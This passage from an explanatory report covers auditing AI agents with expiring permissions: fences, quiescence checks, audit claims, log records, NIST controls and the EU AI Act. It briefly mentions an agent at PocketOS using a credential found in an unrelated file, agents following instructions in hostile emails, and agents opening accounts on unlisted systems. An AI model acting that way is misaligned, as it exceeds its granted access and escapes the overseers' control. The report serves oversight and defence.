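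Each provider, such as the database, the queue or the scheduler, confirms that the cut is genuine and then installs a *fence*, after which it refuses any action under the retired grant. It writes a receipt for every relevant action it accepted before the fence. The provider uses the order of events in its own log to determine which actions came before the fence and which came after, so nobody has to compare the database's clock with the ledger's.

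**Messages in transit.** Suppose the queue reports that it is empty just after it sends a message, and the worker reports that it has no work just before the message arrives. Both reports are true, but the message will still bring work. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique identifier and require exactly one recorded outcome for each: the destination accepts it and accounts for the resulting work, a fence rejects it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. Counting messages wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

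An independent checker then combines the evidence and gives one of three answers:

- *Quiescent*: every system has its fence, every relevant earlier action has a receipt, and every message has an outcome.
- *Not quiescent*: the evidence shows something still open, such as an active job.
- *Indeterminate*: the checker knows of nothing still open, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

On Monday, the process might go as follows.

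| Time | Event | Answer at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00:00 | The ledger records the cut, and the scheduler reports that the nightly job is active | Not quiescent |
| 16:00:01 | The database accepts the agent's last insert | Not quiescent |
| 16:00:02 | The database installs its fence, writes a receipt for the insert, and refuses the sub-agent from then on | Not quiescent |
| 16:00:05 | The scheduler installs its fence and disables the job, but the queue hasn't replied | Indeterminate |
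| 16:00:30 | The queue installs its fence, rejects the retry message and records the outcome | Quiescent |

If the queue never replies, the answer stays indeterminate. The checker doesn't treat a long silence as success.

The finance department's helper can continue only after the system explicitly switches it to the finance grant. To do this, the system makes a fresh decision under that grant and records that the helper's remaining work no longer depends on Monday's approval. The switch can't widen or change that work. Any work that needed both grants has to end, because the finance grant alone was never sufficient.

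### Seventeen tests and eleven assumptions

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, and all 17 gave the expected result. In the most informative cases, a worker program that had already scheduled an action acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

| What the test did after scheduling the action | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
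| Cancelled the task and made the cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, made the cut and installed the fence | 2 | Rejected in both |

Since the action and the order of events were the same each time, the fence must have caused the rejection. It also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded its data before the cut. In the two cases with missing evidence, the result was correctly indeterminate. The remaining cases included messages in transit, switching to another grant, and attempts to reuse old evidence. A separately written checker confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide a violation.

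The tests all ran locally, with harmless records in place of real effects, and Zhu and Wang chose the cases. The tests are good evidence that the program follows the design, but they don't show that any real database, queue or scheduler can provide what the design requires.

The proof that the checker never wrongly answers "quiescent" rests on nine assumptions. The most demanding is probably that the company's list covers every system and channel the agent's work could reach. If the agent opened an account on an unlisted system, the checker can answer "quiescent" while that account is still active. Each piece of work must also record which grant it depends on, and each fence must reliably reject everything that comes after it. Other assumptions include that records can't be forged and that the ledger survives crashes. For the process to finish at all, every system must also eventually respond,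 and the amount of outstanding work must be finite.

### Providers without a fence

Many outside services don't offer a fence, and some don't even report what work they still have. Zhu and Wang prove that examining the remaining evidence more carefully can't make up for this. A provider with nothing left to do can look the same from outside as one with a delayed action still waiting. A checker that answers "quiescent" would be wrong about the second provider, so the only safe answer is "indeterminate", even if no work remains.

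An enforced expiry can sometimes replace a fence. If a provider guarantees that a job can't run after 18:00, the company can wait until then, plus an allowance for clock differences. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if the time source is authenticated and the allowance is stated. They also require the expiry to cover any work derived from the original job, because a job that expires at 18:00 may have started another at 17:59.

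Where there is no such guarantee, the company may be able to block the effect on its own side. For example, suppose the agent set up a webhook at a delivery service to update customers' addresses in the company's database. The company can't tell whether an update is on its way, but its database can reject any that arrive.

This doesn't help when the provider carries out the action. If the agent scheduled 5,000 messages with an email service for 17:00, and the service can't cancel them, customers will receive them whatever the company does at 16:00. To prevent this, the company could hold the messages in its own queue and release each one only when it is due, after checking that Monday's grant is still valid.

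## What an auditor can claim when permissions expire

If an agent's two-hour permission expires at 16:00 and an auditor asks whether the agent changed the customer table after that, the company could answer "the log shows no action after 16:00" or "no action was possible after 16:00". These two claims need different evidence.

A log with no late actions has several possible explanations. The agent may have lost its access at 16:00. It may have kept its access and had no reason to use it, in which case it could still change the table tonight. Or it may have made changes that weren't logged, for example from the temporary server, which bypasses the gateway where the company records the agent's calls.

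To claim that no action was possible, the company has to know how the database decides which requests to accept. Let *A(r, t)* mean that the database accepts request *r* at time *t*, and *V(r, t)* that a valid grant covers the request at that time. The argument needs two premises, each of which must hold for every request the agent could send:

- Complete mediation: **A(r, t) ⇒ V(r, t)**. The database accepts a request only if a valid grant covers it.
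- Expiry: **V(r, t) ⇒ 14:00 ≤ t < 16:00**. Every grant that covers the agent's requests is valid only during those two hours on Monday.

It follows that A(r, t) ⇒ 14:00 ≤ t < 16:00. Neither premise depends on what the agent wanted, so the conclusion is the same whether the agent at 16:05 was idle, confused, or following instructions in a hostile email. This is useful because an auditor can inspect a database's settings far more easily than predict what a language model would have done.

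The auditor still needs support for the premises. Tallam proposes removing expired permissions from the agent's set before applying any policy, rather than marking them as expired, so that a badly written rule can't accept one. Tallam bases this on the structure of the procedure and gives no formal proof. In an existing system, the auditor can read the configuration and send a harmless request with an expired token. A refusal shows that the check worked once, on one route. Refusals in Monday's log also help. A log with twelve refused requests after 16:00 is better evidence than an empty one, because a crashed logger could also leave the log empty.

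### Five claims about Monday

An audit claim is a statement about what an agent did or could have done, together with the evidence and assumptions that support it. Expiring permissions can support at least five such claims. Below, "the agent" includes the sub-agent, the temporary server and anything else that uses permissions from Monday's approval. Suppose the company gave the agent 15-minute access tokens that renew automatically until 16:00, when the server's database password also expires.

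The *permission claim* is that the agent held no valid permission to write to the customer table outside 14:00 to 16:00 on Monday. To make it, the auditor must assume that the company knows every credential the agent could have used on the table, and that each was valid only within those hours. The evidence is the database's list of accounts with their end dates, and the token issuer's records of the tokens it issued, renewed and revoked. One forgotten credential makes the claim false, even if nobody uses it. The agent at PocketOS found such a credential in an unrelated file.

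The *acceptance claim* is that the database accepted no write from the agent outside 14:00 to 16:00 on Monday. It shares the premises of the permission claim, and also assumes that the database checks permission for every write (complete mediation) and that the clock is correct. The auditor therefore also needs the database's settings, test results and clock records. The claim is false if the database checks the password only at login and the agent keeps writing over an open connection after 16:00. It can still be true if the database accepted a batch at 15:59:50 and wrote it at 16:00:20, because the claim concerns only acceptance.

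The company could also support the acceptance claim from the log alone, if the log covers every write to the table by every route. The company would know what the database did on Monday night, but not what the database would have done if the agent had tried to write.

An auditor making the *attribution claim* says, "Every write that the database accepted from the agent between 14:00 and 16:00 belongs to a named session, which a named person approved." The claim requires a complete log, a session identifier that the agent can't choose, and a genuine record of the approval. The auditor matches each write to its session and each session to its approver. The auditor can't make this claim if tasks or agents share a password, because the database's records don't show which of them used it.

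Surapani and colleagues consider a call with a valid credential but no record linking it to a human task more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Microsoft similarly observes that investigations can stall even when the logs exist, because nobody settled whether the agent was acting for itself or for a user.

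Attribution is harder when the sub-agent runs at another company. That company's records may list the parent agent, but someone who steals its signing key can forge a record listing any parent whose records are visible. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, therefore require both companies to sign each delegation, so a thief needs both keys to forge one. In a test with a live model and tools, their system verified all 30 legitimate tasks and rejected a forged delegation signed only with the key of the sub-agent's company. Signing and checking raised the average task time from 771 to 813 milliseconds.

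The *exposure claim* is that anyone who copied one of the agent's access tokens could use that token for at most 15 minutes. This limit covers a theft at the worst possible moment, so the auditor doesn't need to know when a theft occurred, or whether one did. The claim holds only if every system rejects the token after it expires and the token can't be extended. The issuer's records of when each token began and ended provide most of the evidence. A stolen refresh token doesn't break the claim as worded, but it could let a thief get new access tokens, which is a reason to avoid the broader claim that a thief had access for at most 15 minutes.

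The *completion claim* is that nothing under Monday's grant can still take effect. It needs the most evidence because it covers every system the agent's work reached, including rows the database has accepted but not yet written. Zhu and Wang's procedure can supply that evidence by returning "quiescent". The claim fails if the list of systems to check omits even one, such as a delivery service that will send customers a message at 18:00.

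### When the evidence is wrong

Suppose the auditor has accepted all five claims and then discovers one of these problems:

- The agent had a second key to the customer table, with no expiry date.
- The database's clock was three minutes slow.
- The database lost its log of writes from 15:30 to 16:30.
- At 15:55 the token issuer renewed the agent's access until 17:00 and kept no record of doing so.

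The table treats each problem separately and assumes that everything else worked.

| Claim | Second key | Slow clock | Incomplete log | Silent renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Fails | Survives if the end becomes 16:03 | Survives | Fails |
| Acceptance | Needs a complete log | Survives if the end becomes 16:03 | Survives | Needs a complete log |
| Attribution | Fails if the agent wrote with the key during the two hours | Survives | Fails | Survives |
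| Exposure | Survives for the tokens, but doesn't cover the key | Survives if the limit becomes 18 minutes | Survives | Survives if renewal creates a new token |
| Completion | Survives if the key belongs to another grant | Survives | Indeterminate | Survives |

"Needs a complete log" means that expiry no longer rules out a late write. The acceptance claim may still be true if the agent never used its extra access, but the company now has to show that from the database's records.

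A second key would affect every claim, so the auditor should look for one first. The search should start from the customer table rather than the agent, because nobody can list every key an agent might have found, but the database can list every account that can write to the table. That list doesn't show whether the agent has a copy of somebody else's password, so for each account other than the agent's own, the company has to explain why the agent couldn't have used it, for example because the account works only from one employee's laptop.

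A slow clock is hard to detect from the database's own log, where a write made at 16:02 is stamped 15:59. The auditor has to compare the database's clock with another one. The slow clock doesn't affect the completion claim as long as each system directly refused further work under the grant, because Zhu and Wang's procedure relies on the order of events within each system. It would affect the claim if any system had only let a job expire.

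Expiry limits how much doubt a gap in the log creates. The database lost an hour of records, but the agent's permission expired halfway through that hour, so any unrecorded write from the agent must have happened in the first half. Without an expiry, the auditor would have to doubt the whole hour and any gap in the following months.

Tallam proposes a general method for auditing with incomplete records. The auditor uses the surviving records to work out a set of possible actions certain to include everything that happened, and this set shrinks as more records turn up. Each record must identify the records before and after it in the workflow, so that the auditor can distinguish a missing record from a time when nothing happened. In tests on 1,000 synthetic workflows, the method never left out an action that had taken place. Real logs are probably messier, especially when several companies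 keep them.

**Unrecorded renewals.** An unrecorded renewal's effect on the exposure claim depends on how the issuer renews tokens. If it creates a new token, a stolen copy of the old one still expires after 15 minutes. If it extends the old token, the stolen copy also works until 17:00. The completion claim still holds because each system refuses every request made under the retired grant, regardless of the token's expiry time.

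### What scope alone supports

Now suppose the company restricts the agent to inserts and updates on the customer table but sets no end date. With complete mediation, the auditor can say that the agent could not delete a row or change any other table. The claim covers requests the agent never made, and it holds at 14:30 and at midnight. A time limit can't support it, because an agent with broad permissions could delete rows or change other tables during its two hours.

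Without a time limit, the auditor can't say when the agent lost the ability to change the customer table. Suppose somebody finds a batch of wrong addresses 30 days after the move, and nobody knows when they changed. With only the scope limit, the agent could have accepted a bad instruction and changed them at any time in those 720 hours. With the acceptance claim, the company can search just two of those hours for the agent's mistakes and look for other causes in the rest.

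Expiry also makes an auditor's claim easier to maintain. A policy change in December can't alter what the agent was able to do during its two hours of access on Monday, so a well-supported claim about those hours stands unless new evidence overturns it. Any later grant needs its own claims. A claim about a permission with no end has to remain true up to the present, so the auditor has to check the policy's whole history. If an administrator added the payments table to the agent's role for even ten minutes last week, a claim that the agent could never change another table would be false.

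### Correct access, wrong action

An auditor could truthfully sign all five claims above even if the agent had caused a disaster. For example, on Monday at 14:30 the agent could use a valid token in an approved session to assign each customer the address of the next customer in the table, then finish on time and leave nothing behind.

Stronger proof of identity doesn't solve this problem. Surapani and colleagues distinguish evidence that a key holder signed something from evidence that a person understood and intended the result. Signatures can reliably prove that the key holder signed. Surapani and colleagues consider proving understanding and intent an open problem, because there is no cryptographic record of how the model got from an approved task to a particular action. Liu and Yu accept the same limit in their system. If an attacker manipulates an agent into producing a harmful output,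 the software around the agent signs that output, and the signature correctly records where it came from.

A company can narrow the gap by having a person approve the exact action. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment system in which each approval applies to a hash of the payee, the amount and other details. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data does, so the approval no longer matches if any of those details changes. The paper is a company's description of its own design, but the principle is sound for a single payment. It is less helpful for Monday's move, since no manager will read 100,000 rows. A manager could approve the hash of a copy script instead, but could still approve a faulty script, just as they could approve a faulty payment.

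The objection is correct that the claims don't show whether the agent copied the rows properly. Somebody has to compare the rows to find that out, but the claims make the agent's work easier to judge. The attribution claim gives the reviewer a list of the writes to examine, and the acceptance claim means the list can't grow after 16:00, so the review can finish. If the reviewer finds the scrambled addresses, the company can use the session identifier to reverse the agent's writes while keeping changes that customers made themselves.

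The claims also apply to an untested agent, since they depend on credentials, checks and records. But a manager may read "all permissions expired on time" as "the agent did a good job". The auditor can reduce that risk by adding a sentence to the findings, such as "We did not assess whether the copied records were correct."

### What the log must contain

Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, its role and effective scope, the resource, the action, the time, and the user the agent acted for. Each entry should also include identifiers that connect the agent's decision to the tool call and to the system that carried it out. Microsoft considers a log of only the model's replies useless for an investigation because it leaves out the calls and the decisions to allow them. Surapani and colleagues would also record which policy rule matched and how permission had passed between agents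 at the time of the call.

For claims about time, the company needs a history of the permissions as well as the actions.

| Record | What it should contain | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Identifier, approver, scope, conditions, start and end | Permission, attribution |
| Credential | Identifier, grant, holder, time of issue and expiry, but never the secret itself | Permission, exposure |
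| Renewal | Credential, old end, new end, time, and the person or rule that approved it | Permission, exposure |
| Request | Session, grant, agent, resource, operation, time, and whether the system accepted it | Acceptance, attribution |
| Effect | Original request, outcome, and time it took effect | Completion |
| End of the grant | Cause, time, and confirmation from each system | Permission, completion |
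| State of the log | Failures, restarts, missing periods and clock corrections | Acceptance, attribution |

Each renewal needs its own record. Suppose the manager approves access from 14:00 to 16:00, an automatic rule extends it to 17:00, and the system overwrites the end time in the original grant. The record now shows the manager approving access until 17:00, so an auditor would wrongly hold the manager responsible for the extra hour. In Tallam's design, every permission has an end, and long jobs continue through a series of renewals that an auditor can see. Recording these renewals needn't take much storage, since two hours of 15-minute tokens require only seven.

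The auditor can't infer from the grant record alone that the permission was valid at 15:30, because somebody may have revoked it at 15:20. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, a permanent record shows who granted what and for which period, and the system separately checks the current status each time the agent relies on the grant. The result of that check belongs in the request record.

The log also needs protection from the agent. In a *hash chain*, each record contains a hash of the one before it, so removing a record from the middle breaks the chain. Tallam notes that anyone who holds a later record, or a signed copy of the chain's latest hash, can detect a deletion. The company could send the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes, so that nobody could cut off the end of the log unnoticed. A hash chain can't reveal an action that no system recorded.

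A more detailed log is also more attractive to a thief. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete record may contain the whole task, personal data and details of the tokens. For the database move, the company could record row numbers and hashes instead of copying customers' addresses into the log. It would also have to decide how long to keep the records, since investigators may need all of them months later.

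### What the NIST catalogue requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the main catalogue of security controls for American federal systems, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Other organisations may use it voluntarily. FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, publishes the current wording in *Access Control (AC)* and *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. Under most of the controls, each organisation sets the durations itself.

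| Control | What it requires | Claim it helps to support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary accounts, AC-2(2) | Remove or disable them automatically after a set period | Permission | Tokens that aren't tied to such an account |
| Expired accounts, AC-2(3) | Disable them within a set period | Permission | Access between expiry and disabling |
| Changes to accounts, AC-2(4) | Record creation, changes and removal automatically | Permission | Copies of existing passwords |
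| Access decisions, AC-24 | Apply the chosen decisions to each access request | Acceptance | Work already accepted |
| Session termination, AC-12 | End a session automatically under set conditions | Permission | Processes meant to continue |
| Contents of records, AU-3 | Record the event, time, place, source, outcome and identities | Attribution | Who approved the session |
| Time stamps, AU-8 | Use a known relation to UTC and a set precision | Acceptance, exposure | How precise is precise enough |
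| Non-repudiation, AU-10 | Provide irrefutable evidence of who performed chosen actions | Attribution | Whether anyone intended the result |

The rule for temporary accounts fits an agent's database password well. According to NIST's explanation, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, these accounts should be removed after a predefined period rather than at the administrator's convenience. The rule for expired accounts allows some delay. If the organisation gives itself a day to disable them, and the database doesn't check the end date itself, an account that expires at 16:00 on Monday may still work on Tuesday morning.

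The rule on session termination, AC-12, has a more serious gap. NIST explains that ending a session ends all its processes except those the user specifically created to continue afterwards. This exception makes sense for a scientist who leaves a long calculation running overnight, but it also covers Monday's nightly copy job and may cover the temporary server. The company could satisfy the control at 16:00 and still have the job overwrite customers' new addresses at 02:00. Evidence of compliance with AC-12 therefore can't support the completion claim.

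An auditor should check the clock as well as the format of the time stamps, because a clock that is three minutes slow can still produce perfectly formatted ones. myctrl.tools' *AU-8 Time Stamps* reproduces NIST's explanation that precision in this control refers to how closely a system's clock matches a reference clock. Open Security Architecture notes that NIST has moved the detailed controls on synchronisation from AU-8 to a separate control, SC-45.

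Some of the most useful controls apply only to Class D, FedRAMP's most demanding category. These include irrefutable evidence of who acted and a single audit trail that puts records from different systems on a common timeline. Every class listed must alert somebody when logging fails, but FedRAMP assigns none of them the control that shuts the system down after such a failure. An agent could therefore keep working while its log is broken, so a company that wants to make the attribution claim should probably stop the agent until logging resumes.

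Together, these controls can provide good evidence for the permission and acceptance claims, and some evidence for the attribution claim. They help with the exposure claim only if the organisation sets and enforces a token lifetime.

### Agent standards and the EU AI Act

NIST has started work on AI agents specifically but hasn't yet produced a standard for them that an auditor could test against. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists largely of questions, including how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether the information attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task. In the same paper, NIST invited comments on auditing and on proof of who acted.

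The attribution claim would depend partly on whether the agent's identity is fixed or changes with the task. If the identity information names the task, an auditor can read the task from each log entry. If the identity is fixed, as Microsoft prefers, the log needs a separate identifier for the session or grant. Without one, an auditor could not distinguish Monday's move from the agent's other jobs.

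Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of them. On its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST invites further comments on a rolling basis.

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Surapani and colleagues identify four articles that matter most here:

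- Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically over their lifetime.
- Article 13 requires enough information for the organisation using the system to interpret its output.
- Article 14 requires that people can monitor the system, intervene and interrupt it.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs.

Moving a customer table probably isn't high-risk. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work in otherwise sensitive fields if they don't materially influence a decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so an agent that used the same company's records to rank job applicants could face much stricter rules.

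For a high-risk system, Articles 12 and 19 would help preserve the evidence for the attribution claim. Surapani and colleagues stress that the Act requires outcomes such as traceability and oversight but doesn't prescribe a technical design. A provider could therefore keep excellent logs of an agent whose permissions never expire, and those logs wouldn't support the permission claim. Article 14 comes closest to the completion claim, because interrupting an agent is of limited use if its queued work continues. Showing that nothing under the interrupted grant can still take effect is better evidence of effective oversight than showing only that somebody pressed a stop button.
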